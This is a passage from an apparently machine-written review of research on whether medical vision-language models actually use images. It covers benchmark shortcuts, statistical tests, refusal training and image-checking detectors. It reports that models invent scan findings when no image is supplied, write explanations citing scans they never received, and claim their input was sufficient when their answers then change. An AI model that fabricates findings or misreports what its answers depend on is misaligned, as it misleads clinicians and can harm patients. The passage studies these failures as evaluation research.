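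Professional examinations provide more suggestive evidence. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested six model settings, each with two prompts, on the 2026 Spanish specialty examinations. In the medical examination, where the models received the images, they answered 89.9% of image questions and 96.6% of other questions correctly, a gap of about 7 percentage points. In the nursing and pharmacy examinations, where the researchers withheld the images, the models scored 71.2% and 95.1%, a gap of about 24 points.

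This comparison can't establish how much the images helped, because the examinations differ in content as well as in whether images were supplied. Each figure for image questions is also based on only 24 questions, although the 12 combinations of setting and prompt produced 288 answers to them. The 71.2% score is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the text was evidently enough to answer many of the questions.

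Running the same questions with and without their images avoids the confounding. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) did this with 286 questions from Polish specialist examinations. The models received the answer options alone, the options with the question, the options with the image, or all three. They were not told when an image was missing, so the result didn't also depend on a prompt asking them to guess.

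The models got more useful information from the question than from the image, and did worse on questions that depended mainly on the image. The images contributed little even though the researchers judged that only 15 of the 286 questions could be answered reliably without them.

### Changed answers behind an unchanged average

An average can stay still while many individual answers change. Suppose an image corrects 100 wrong answers and spoils 100 right ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but the image has affected at least 200 answers. For any two image conditions,

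difference in accuracy = visual benefit − visual harm

Visual benefit is the share of questions that the model gets right only with the correct image, and visual harm is the share it gets right only with the replacement. In Wang's test of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the benefit was 29.05% (581 questions) and the harm was 8.60% (172 questions), so accuracy was about 20 points higher with the correct image.

The same problem arises when researchers compare two versions of a model. After Wang trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B further on this type of question, its accuracy with the correct image rose by only 1.1 points, as it gained 209 correct answers and lost 187. But the model got less from the images than before, with its visual benefit falling by 2.4 points.

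A low rate of visual harm isn't always a good sign either, because a model that changes its answers less often has fewer chances to be harmed by the image and fewer to benefit from it. Measured against shuffled images, CORAL's harm rate was 6%, compared with 14% for the original model, and Zafar and colleagues present this as one of its main improvements. But CORAL also gave the same answer to the real and shuffled images 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original. By the formula above, visual benefit fell from about 27% for the original to 22.5% for CORAL.

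These rates must be calculated by counting individual questions. Zafar and colleagues also report a benefit rate against no image, and for all four models it exactly equals the difference in average accuracy. If they had calculated it by counting questions, this would mean that no model ever got a question right without the image and wrong with it. That is hard to believe across 1,600 pairs of answers, so the published rates are probably just differences in average accuracy.

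### Intervals and equivalence tests

Every condition should use the same patients or questions, so that the analysis can compare each answer with its own counterpart. If b answers become correct and c become wrong among n questions, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For Wang's 209 gains and 187 losses among 2,000 questions, this gives a 95% interval of −0.85 to +3.05 points, the same interval Wang got by resampling the questions. Ignoring the pairing would widen the margin on either side from about 2 points to about 3.

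When each patient contributes several questions, the answers aren't independent. Liu and colleagues had more than 13 questions per patient on average, so they resampled whole patients to calculate their confidence intervals. They also corrected for 30 comparisons, since about one or two would look significant by chance even if images had no effect.

A non-significant difference in accuracy does not prove that the image made no difference, though it is commonly mistaken for proof. Suppose the image improves accuracy by 10 percentage points in a study of 50 patients, and changes whether the model is right or wrong in 30% of cases. The study has only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. If it finds none, researchers might wrongly report that the model ignores the image.

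Researchers need an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. They choose a margin before seeing the results, such as 5 points, and test whether the true difference is above −5 and whether it is below +5. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. GPT-5.2's gain of 0.049 on the liver CT report questions was within Liu and colleagues' margin of 0.05, but its interval extended past that margin, so they could not call the effect negligible.

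The equivalence margin needs a clinical justification. Lotfinia and colleagues used 10 points, so Qwen3-VL-32B counted as equivalent to the text-only model despite a 7.7-point advantage (90% interval 5.6 to 9.6) that was significantly greater than zero. Whether such an advantage is negligible depends on what the missed findings would mean for patients.

Equivalence tests also need a lot of data. Suppose the image changes 20% of answers from wrong to right or right to wrong, equally in both directions. About 700 patients then give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, while a 2-point margin takes more than 4,000. Under these assumptions, the MRI study's two groups, with 1,772 and 1,336 people, would each be large enough for the 5-point margin. The interaction between preamble and image is harder to measure because it combines the random errors of two content effects. If those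 errors are equal and independent, measuring the interaction as precisely as a single content effect takes twice as many patients.

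## Explanations that cite scans the model never received

A vision-language model can write that a patient has reduced volume in the frontal cortex without receiving a scan. A doctor who reads this in the model's explanation will naturally assume that the model found it in the scan. The doctor usually sees just one answer and a written explanation, and testing whether the model relies on images, by swapping or erasing them, takes a research team and hundreds of cases.

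### Two meanings of "faithful"

In the MRI study, an explanation is faithful if it sticks to the input and adds no unverified information. Researchers who study explanations often use "faithful" more strictly, to mean that the explanation gives the real reasons for the answer.

An explanation can cite the record accurately but omit something that changed the diagnosis. Suppose a model receives a record with a high stress score and a preamble announcing an MRI. It diagnoses depression and cites the stress score. If the model would have answered "Control" without the preamble, its explanation leaves out the preamble's effect on the diagnosis.

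The stricter sense is hard to test because nobody can read a model's reasons directly. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, therefore use a behavioural version, in which a model's account of how it depends on an input is faithful if it matches what the model does when researchers remove or supply that input. They acknowledge the objection that this may show only that a model is consistent with itself, not how it computed the answer.

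Reading the explanation cannot replace such a test. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without an image. Their small text-only model wrote explanations of chest X-rays that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

Even if a model's explanation draws on the image, its diagnosis may not have. Javadov and colleagues describe work by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who found that images contribute more to models' explanations than to their answers. A model could base its diagnosis on the record and then use the scan to justify it.

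### A psychologist's ratings of 48 explanations

Vu and Balloccu asked a clinical psychologist to rate explanations by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model whose depression score rose most with the preamble alone. They sampled 12 explanations per class (depression or control) from the text-only condition and 12 per class from the full-input condition. The psychologist gave each one a score from 1 to 4, in half-point steps, on three criteria:

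- faithfulness: whether it sticks to the input without adding unverified information
- clinical accuracy and safety: whether its conclusions are correct, safe and in line with clinical standards
- diagnostic reasoning: whether it explains the diagnosis clearly and logically

| Mean rating | Faithfulness | Clinical accuracy and safety | Diagnostic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, control | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
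| Text-only, depression | 2.08 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Full input, control | 2.79 | 2.63 | 2.96 |
| Full input, depression | 2.83 | 2.46 | 2.83 |

The rubric treats scores of 3 and 4 as acceptable, although nobody has validated that cut-off clinically. Every mean is below 3, and the explanations still included unverified clinical details when the model had the full input. However, they scored higher with the full input on all three criteria. Averaged over the two classes, faithfulness rose by 0.69 points, reasoning by 0.58 and clinical accuracy by 0.33.

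With only twelve explanations per group, the mean ratings are rough estimates. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin around each mean is about half a point, so 2.83 and 2.96 are not clearly below 3. The margin for the difference between the means of all 24 text-only explanations and all 24 full-input ones would also be nearly half a point. The gains in faithfulness and reasoning would exceed that margin, but the gain in clinical accuracy would not.

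The scores also depend on a single rater. A strict rater could push all the means below 3 without changing the comparison between conditions. A rater impressed by anatomical detail would favour the full-input explanations, and that detail would also reveal which condition an explanation came from. Vu and Balloccu treat the ratings as descriptive and leave a study with several raters to future work.

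According to the paper's ethics statement, the psychologist reviewed only model-generated outputs. If the psychologist didn't have the participants' records, the faithfulness scores can only reflect how well supported the details sounded.

The clinical accuracy scores don't seem to match the accuracy of the diagnoses. It isn't clear whether "class" means the person's true diagnosis or the model's answer, but the mismatch appears either way. If it means the true diagnosis, the controls' score rose from 2.25 with text only to 2.63 with the full input, even though the share of the cohort's healthy people whom the model labelled ill rose from zero to about a third. If it means the model's answer, the score for "depression" answers rose from 2.17 to 2.46, while the share of those answers that were correct fell from 100% to 63%. The small samples may not match these overall rates, but the ratings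 could easily have rewarded better writing.

Higher ratings therefore don't show that the model used the scan. The full input includes written volumes for 48 brain regions, which give the model more true details to cite, whether or not they affect its diagnosis. Explanations from the preamble-only condition would be more revealing, because any specific MRI finding in them must be invented. Explanations from the swapped-image condition would show whether the model describes a brain when given a picture of a dog.

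### Invented findings lean towards serious disease

Invented findings might do less harm if they were always normal. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any: a brain MRI, a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a pathology slide and a photograph patients had taken of their own skin. They repeated each question 200 times, changing only the random seed.

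"Normal" and "no diagnosis found" were among the most common results. The second category combines refusals, empty responses and replies that acknowledged the missing image. Diseases were more common overall and included melanoma, carcinoma and ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

The 200 repetitions measure how much one model's answers to one question vary, so other models or wordings might not produce the same lean. Asking for a diagnosis may itself suggest that something is wrong.

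Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation. If a model has learned to answer question q about an image v, it may respond to a missing image by filling in v*, the image its training makes most likely for that question:

P(answer | q, no image) ≈ P(answer | q, v*)

People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so the photograph most likely to accompany a question about a mole may show a worrying one. This resembles the idea that the MRI preamble favours depression because models associate scans with illness. However, Ahmed and colleagues assume, without testing it, that models fill in images this way. One test would be to compare how often a model invents each diagnosis with how often that disease appears in its training images.

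### An upload that fails silently

Asadi and colleagues warn that an image can go missing in an upload or inside a larger automated system without anyone noticing. Suppose a patient photographs a mole using a clinic's app that relies on a model for diagnosis. The upload fails, but the app still sends the model a request to diagnose the mole.

1. The model receives only the text, and no error occurs.
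2. The text still asks for a diagnosis of "this skin lesion". The model may ask for the photograph, but it may instead describe a lesion and diagnose melanoma.
3. The app saves the answer in the patient's record and passes it to a program that books appointments. That program has no photograph to check it against.
4. The patient receives an urgent referral for a melanoma that nobody has seen.

The model could also invent a harmless mole at step 2. The app would then reassure the patient, and a real melanoma could go untreated. This may be the more dangerous error, since an urgent referral at least leads to a doctor examining the skin. In both cases, the explanation looks like any other, so a doctor reading it has no particular reason to doubt it.

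The clinic can prevent this failure without changing the model by having the app count the attached images before sending the question and stop if there are none. That check won't catch a black picture or another patient's photograph.

### Training a model not to mention MRI

Vu and Balloccu tried to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to stop citing MRI findings. They used preference training, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the rejected one. Their version also trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses directly.

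They built 17,202 pairs from the twelve models' responses to the cognitive-decline data in OASIS-3. The preferred response in each pair was a correct diagnosis from the text-only condition. The rejected response mentioned MRI findings, brain parcellation or similar, and could come from the text-only, preamble-only or full-input condition. About half the pairs concerned people with cognitive decline.

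They then tested the trained model on the FOR2107 depression data:

| Condition | F1 before | F1 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 0.153 | 0.459 | +0.306 |
| Preamble-only | 0.728 | 0.496 | −0.232 |
| Full input | 0.723 | 0.477 | −0.246 |

The trained model never referred to MRI findings or brain parcellation in this test, and the framing effect on F1 shrank from 0.575 to 0.037. But after training, all three scores were below the 0.57 that a model would get by diagnosing everyone with depression.

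Vu and Balloccu consider two explanations. The first, entanglement, is that the same underlying behaviour produces both the model's high score with the preamble and its tendency to cite MRI, so suppressing one suppresses the other. The second, surface suppression, is that the model separately learns to avoid MRI language. The score might then fall because the model has lost a useful cue in the text, while its deeper reasoning stays the same.

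The training pairs can't distinguish between these explanations because few responses with a correct diagnosis mentioned MRI and few with an incorrect diagnosis left it out. A better dataset would include all four combinations in equal numbers. The researchers could sample more varied responses, edit existing ones or generate new ones, but edited and generated responses would need a lot of expert checking.

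The model gives its diagnosis before its explanation, so removing MRI language from the explanation can't by itself change the diagnosis. Training must also have changed how the model chooses a category. It may just have lowered the model's threshold for diagnosing illness, since about half the preferred responses diagnosed illness, which the original model rarely did from text alone. Precision and recall after training would help test this, but Vu and Balloccu report only F1.

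The pairs also penalised any mention of MRI, true or false. A model that receives real brain volumes and uses them should be able to cite them. Training it never to cite them could hide its use of the scan from a doctor and would make its explanations less faithful.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models to decline when the image doesn't support the question. They argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to look at the image if the text already predicts the answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best one that uses them, but only by

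H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image V is also known. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information the image adds. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" 98% of the time and the image always determines the answer, the image adds only 0.14 bits. If both answers are equally common, it adds 1 bit. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or wrong images, so the model gets no training in declining to answer them.

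The TIDE method first trains the connector between the visual encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. It then trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. The model has to answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the other three.

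The researchers tested 15 trained versions of ten models on 1,000 new questions. The models gave mirage answers to 45.0–88.2% of the black and wrong images before training and 2.9–18.1% afterwards. The true rates are probably lower, because human checkers agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage labels.

The downside was that models also refused valid images. The table shows averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in random seed.

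| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages with a wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages with a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid images wrongly refused | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The four runs refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3%, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The runs with the fewest mirages tended to refuse the most valid images, which suggests that the runs differed partly in their threshold for declining. The researchers could adjust that threshold after training. In one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut wrongly refused images from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

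Further experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a separate set of 500 questions, tested which training examples mattered:

| Training examples | Mirages, black image | Mirages, wrong image of same kind | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
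| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

Training only on valid examples made the model answer almost every question, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own scans could make mirages more common. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images didn't teach it to refuse questions about bad images. Teaching it to refuse questions about black images eliminated mirages only for black images.

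### Checking the image before releasing an answer

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the model unchanged and checks whether the image fits the question. If it doesn't, the system refuses instead of returning the model's answer. Three of the researchers also worked on TIDE.

The detector uses CLIP, a separate network that learned to match pictures with text. CLIP processes the picture's patches through 32 layers. At each layer, the detector finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. When the image fits, this average tends to rise in the later layers, while for an unrelated image it usually stays fairly flat. The detector combines these measurements into a score:

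score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late similarity + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The final similarity compares the question with the whole picture. The late similarity is the patch average over the later half of the layers. The gain is the late similarity minus the patch average over the earlier half, and the slope is the trend across all layers. A fuller version of the detector also uses the picture's brightness statistics, its likely type and the vision-language model's judgement of whether the picture fits.

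Miah and colleagues tested 14 models on 19,004 inputs, of which a quarter had the right image, half had a wrong one and a quarter had a black one. Their mirage rate is the share of all inputs that had a wrong or black image and still got an answer, so a system that answers everything scores 75%. The models scored 57.3% to 75.0% on their own, 7.5% with the basic detector and 5.9% to 7.2% with the fuller one. Even with a detector, then, roughly 8% to 10% of the inputs with wrong or black images got an answer.

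The fuller detector also refused between 19% and 37% of valid images, depending on the model. This would be a serious problem in a clinic where bad images are rare. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the lowest refusal rate for valid images. If 100 of 10,000 requests had a bad image, in the same mix as in the test, the system using this model would stop about 91 of the 100 but also refuse about 1,900 of the 9,900 valid images. A clinic could choose a more lenient threshold, but that would let more bad images through.

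The simplest part of the system, a brightness check, is enough to detect a failed upload. It caught all 4,751 black images and wrongly flagged 120 of 14,253 real ones, mostly pictures with little contrast. Miah and colleagues suggest replacing a missing image with a black one so that the same check catches it.

Another patient's chest X-ray is much harder to detect. On one chest X-ray benchmark, the basic detector did no better than chance at telling the right image from another X-ray. TIDE's remaining mirages were also most common with chest X-rays. This is unsurprising, because a question such as "Is there fluid around the lungs?" makes sense for almost any chest X-ray. Checking the patient's identity in the image file against the record would be more promising.

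Ahmed and colleagues compared their training with several existing detectors on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One detector matched the trained model's mirage rate of 6.0% and refused slightly fewer valid images (25.8% compared with 29.2%). But the trained model correctly answered 45.4% of the questions with valid images, while the original model answered 55.2% correctly on its own and only 38.4% with the detector. Training can improve some answers as well as prevent others, which a detector cannot do because it only discards them.

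### Asking the model whether it needs the missing input

Asking the model whether it has enough information would be simpler. Javadov and colleagues tried this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four non-medical tasks. The models had to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, solve two sets of mathematical problems that appeared both as text and as a picture, and answer driving questions with two groups of camera views.

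Each model received one of the two inputs and was asked for its answer, the answer it would give with both inputs, and whether the one it had was sufficient. It then received both. The table shows the median share of answers that models predicted would change and the share that actually changed.

| Task | Predicted to change | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics: parity of a function | 0% | 7.4% |
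| Mathematics: maximum flow in a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% |

More answers changed than the models had predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and input. In the other two, no answers changed. The film figure is high partly because any difference in the list of genres counts as a change, but a looser rule still gives 62.9%. The gap also remained when the researchers reworded the request.

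When models said that their information was insufficient, they were usually right. On the film task, the answer then changed in 77.6% of these cases. But models had given this warning for only 13.9% of the answers that changed, so a model's statement that its information is sufficient is weak evidence that it is.

Models made similar mistakes about inputs they had received. They described both the plot summary and the poster as necessary for 14.3% of films, but for 38.0%, neither input alone produced the answer they gave with both. They did better on the driving task, where the researchers knew which cameras showed the evidence. When a model identified only one group of cameras as the source of its answer, that group showed the evidence 97.3% of the time, although this doesn't prove that the answer depended on those cameras.

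Researchers could use the same approach on the MRI study's models. They could give Qwen2.5-VL-3B a patient's record, ask whether an MRI would change its diagnosis, and then add only the preamble. For more than half the patients with depression, the preamble alone changed the diagnosis.

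## What a clinical benchmark score can and cannot show

A hospital choosing a diagnostic model will probably look at benchmark scores rather than swap scans or delete sentences to see what happens. A high score on medical images does not guarantee that the model reads scans well or that it will help with patients, and the reasons are different in each case.

### Construct validity

A construct is the ability that a test is supposed to measure. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating the score as a measure of that ability. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions about medical images. Its construct is the ability to choose the best answer by combining the image, the relevant clinical text and the meaning of the answer options. The paper uses the term "reasoning inflation" for cases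 where a model can earn part of its score in some easier way, but people still take the whole score as evidence of image-based reasoning.

A benchmark's validity depends partly on what its score is used to claim. If models can answer the questions from the text alone, the benchmark is a bad test of image reading, but it may still be a good test of medical knowledge.

The usual argument from a benchmark to a clinic runs as follows:

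1. The model has a high score on questions about medical images.
2. Therefore, it reads the images.
3. Therefore, it will help with patients.

If a researcher adds a scan and a sentence announcing it, and a model's diagnostic score rises, the sentence may have caused the rise. This framing effect undermines the inference that the model read the image. The higher score also may not mean that the model diagnoses better when told a scan is present, because a lower threshold for a positive diagnosis can raise F1 without making the model better at distinguishing patients who have the disease from those who don't.

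Even when the prompt stays the same, a high score is weaker evidence that a model can read medical images if the questions can be answered without the image or if test items leaked into the training data. A model that works out the answer from a patient's symptoms has still shown some medical knowledge, while a model that saw the question and its answer during training may only have shown that it remembers them.

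A model that can read medical images may still fail with patients because of misleading text. For example, it may read an X-ray correctly when given only the image, but abandon that reading when the patient's record contains an error. If every record in the benchmark is accurate, better prompts or new questions would not reveal this problem.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA is the clearest case of a benchmark that can be answered without the images. It has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions ask, for example, whether a finding is present, where it is, or which diagnosis fits best.

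Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot take images as input, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set. On a private set of test questions, it scored higher than every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

The model can't have memorised the private questions, and Alibaba released the model's original version about nine months before ReXVQA appeared. The model must therefore have learned patterns that the training and test questions share. Asadi and colleagues suggest several possible sources of such patterns in benchmarks, including how common each diagnosis is, wrong options that are easy to rule out, and regularities in questions written with language models.

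This result is mainly evidence about ReXVQA rather than about the models that lost. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 ReXVQA questions beforehand, and their lower score does not show that they ignored the X-rays. Likewise, the frontier models may have read the X-rays fairly well and still lost to a model that had learned the patterns in the answer key.

A model that has never received an X-ray can beat radiologists on ReXVQA, so beating them on this benchmark isn't evidence that a model reads X-rays better than they do. A fairer test of what the images add would be to train two copies of a vision-language model on the same questions, one with the X-rays and one without, and compare their scores.

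Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks to keep test questions out of training data. But ReXVQA's private test set shows that private questions can still share patterns with public ones. Liu and colleagues' benchmark, built from private radiology reports, had a similar weakness. Given a blank image, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored almost twice the chance rate on one set of its questions.

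### Clues in the options, the question and the picture

Wang and colleagues looked for the sources of such clues in 7,706 questions from six medical datasets, including image challenges from the medical journals *JAMA* and *NEJM*. They tested 13 configurations of open models with and without the image and with and without the question text, but always with the answer options. The table shows average accuracy.

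| | No image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% | 43.8% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 62.6% |

The image adds 14.1 points when the models have only the options, but 8.7 points when they also have the question. The question and the image therefore seem to provide some of the same information. A small gain from the image on a test like this doesn't necessarily mean that a model reads images badly, because the text may already reveal the answer.

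The answer options alone contain strong clues. The researchers trained a simple model to guess the answer from only the options, facts derived from them (such as their length) and the name of the dataset. Its accuracy was 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, one of the six datasets, where random guessing would get 20%, and 51.7% on the *JAMA* questions, where random guessing would get 25%.

To test whether such clues affect ordinary models, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 remove one clue at a time from questions without changing the correct answer. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on both versions.

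| Clue removed | Questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option is noticeably longer or more specific | 306 | −6.6 points |
| Only the correct option gives a location, direction or range | 101 | −4.8 points |
| Wrong options contain words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.5 points |

After the length edits, models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This shift fits the idea that the models had been using length to choose answers. It isn't conclusive, because a longer wrong answer may also be more convincing, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

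Other clues are in the images themselves. Automated checks of 13,940 images found 4,970 with visible markings such as arrows or overlays. In an experiment with 200 images, removing such hints lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.8 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Printed text that could reveal or strongly suggest the answer was much rarer, with 65 high-risk cases.

These visual clues complicate the tests for image use. If a model finds a tumour by following an arrow, its accuracy will fall when somebody removes or swaps the picture, so it will appear to be reading the scan. It is using the image, but a patient's new scan won't have an arrow. In some questions the arrow is legitimate because it marks the structure the question asks about, so Wang and colleagues judge each clue question by question instead of excluding whole categories.

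### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for removing compromised questions from an existing benchmark:

1. Give every model in the comparison the benchmark without its images, using a prompt that doesn't admit they are missing.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, and delete whatever it can answer too.
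4. Test the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

They applied the cleaning procedure, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. The arrows in the table show accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
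| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

In the MicroVQA row, three frontier models do about as well as random guessing on microscope images once the compromised questions are removed, but much of the drop in their scores probably comes from the cleaning method.

The trouble is that a model can answer a question correctly by luck. If m models guess independently among k options, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is

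1 − (1 − 1/k)^m

Asadi and colleagues list MicroVQA's options as A to E. With five options, random guessing by three models would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. The share would be higher if some questions have fewer options, and it also rises with the number of models, reaching 89% with ten.

The models did better than random guessing without images, so the text must contain some clues. Checking whether the models succeeded on the same questions helps show how much the removals depended on the questions themselves. A question survived only if all three models got it wrong without images. If their successes on MicroVQA had been unrelated, about 1,042 × 0.562 × 0.551 × 0.679 = 219 questions would have survived, where each decimal is the share that one model got wrong. In fact, 240 did. The models' successes therefore overlapped only slightly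 more than they would by chance, which is odd if most of the deleted questions had an answer that any good language model could work out. Shared clues seem to matter more on MedXpertQA-MM, where 514 questions survived compared with 354 expected, and on MMMU-Pro, where 428 survived compared with about 250 expected.

B-Clean also deletes many questions where the image did help. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without them, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. Only 37 of its correct answers are in the cleaned benchmark, so B-Clean deleted at least 148 of those 185 because other models had answered them blind. For Gemini-3-Pro, the same calculation gives at least 326 deleted out of 382. Some of these answers may have been lucky too, but the cleaned score leaves out most of what the images added.

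GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the 240 questions left after B-Clean correctly, fewer than the 48 expected from random guessing among five options. Suppose a model ignores images and always picks the option that best fits the text. On 100 questions without useful clues, it gets about 20 right. B-Clean deletes those 20, and the model repeats its wrong answers on the other 80 and scores zero. A model that made a fresh random guess each time would still score about 20%. A score below chance therefore suggests that the model tends to repeat its text-based answer when it can't read the image, and that B-Clean has removed the questions where that answer was right. The shortfall could also be bad luck, since random guessing would score this low about one time in 20.

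Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are not absolute measures and are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They note that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. But after cleaning, the models that swapped places are only one or two points apart on about 500 questions, well within sampling error. A simpler way to measure what the images add is to keep every question and count each model's visual benefit and harm. A question that a model can answer without the image is still worth reviewing and perhaps rewriting.

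MedQA-MM, the cleaned benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, shows similar signs of selection. They chose its 1,000 questions from 4,432, partly for their difficulty and dependence on images.

| MedQA-MM | No image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 12.3% | 28.5% |
| Question and options | 5.2% | 26.6% |

If the questions mostly have five options, an accuracy of 5.2% is far below the 20% expected by chance. Deleting the question text more than doubles the accuracy, even though a model should not do better with less information. This could happen if the selection favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer, though refusals may also have contributed. Any change to the input would then tend to raise the score towards chance, so the 21-point gain from adding the image cannot be attributed to image reading alone.

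Choosing questions that models fail can also increase the share of flawed questions in a benchmark. Wang and colleagues classified 70 errors on MedQA-MM and attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the question or its data, and 15 to failures of visual understanding. They claim only that the benchmark has fewer shortcuts, and say it still needs further checks before release.

### When the text contradicts the X-ray

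The benchmarks discussed so far mostly pair an image with accurate text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) made the two conflict. They asked eight models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was abnormal. Half were normal, and half had one of five abnormalities. In one condition, they replaced the accompanying text with text from a patient who had the opposite label. In another, they kept the text and replaced the X-ray.

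| Accuracy | Matching text and X-ray | Text only | X-ray only | Text replaced | X-ray replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

In the last column, the correct answer is still the original one, which matches the text. A high figure there means the model kept following the text after the X-ray had changed.

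The fall from 0.83 to 0.18 is what we would expect from a model that simply relied on the text. If a model ignores the X-ray and agrees with the text's label 83% of the time, it will be right 83% of the time when the text is accurate and 17% of the time when the text has the opposite label. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are within a point of this. Both could get some information from an X-ray on its own, but adding the X-ray to the text did not improve their scores. Telling models to prioritize the image over the text made no meaningful difference either.

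The paper also reports that 0.66 of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers became wrong when the text changed. This seems too low. If accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.17, at least 0.66 of all answers must have changed from right to wrong, which is about 80% of the initially correct answers. The published figure is probably a share of all cases rather than of the correct answers.

How worrying this is depends on what the text contained. Restrepo and colleagues describe it sometimes as the patient's clinical history and sometimes as the radiologist's report. The labels in this X-ray collection come from the reports, a point Lotfinia and colleagues make about such tests in general. If the models received the whole report, they had the radiologist's written findings, and relying on those over their own weaker reading of the scan is reasonable. If they received only the history, they gave background information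 more weight than the scan. The text-only scores don't fit either description very well, because an accuracy of 0.83 seems low for a model with the full report and high for one with only the reason for the examination.

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) avoids part of this problem by first testing what each model can do with the image alone. The study added reliable or misleading context to 240 chest X-ray cases, producing 2,522 versions. The context was text, an earlier X-ray or, in some cases, markings on the image. The study then measured how often misleading context made a model abandon a correct answer.

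Depending on the source, misleading text caused such a switch in 46% to 78% of cases on average, and misleading visual context did so in 36% to 62%. The new answers agreed with the false information 74.6% of the time after misleading text, but only 17.6% of the time after misleading visual context. The text seems to have steered the models toward a specific answer, while the visual context mostly disrupted their answers. Lee and colleagues observed this with prompts that asked for a direct answer, so it may not hold for models that reason at length first.

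This is a problem even for a model that reads X-rays well. An ordinary benchmark might correctly show that the model can identify fluid around the lungs, but not that it will still do so when a preliminary note says the lungs are clear.

### From reading images to helping patients

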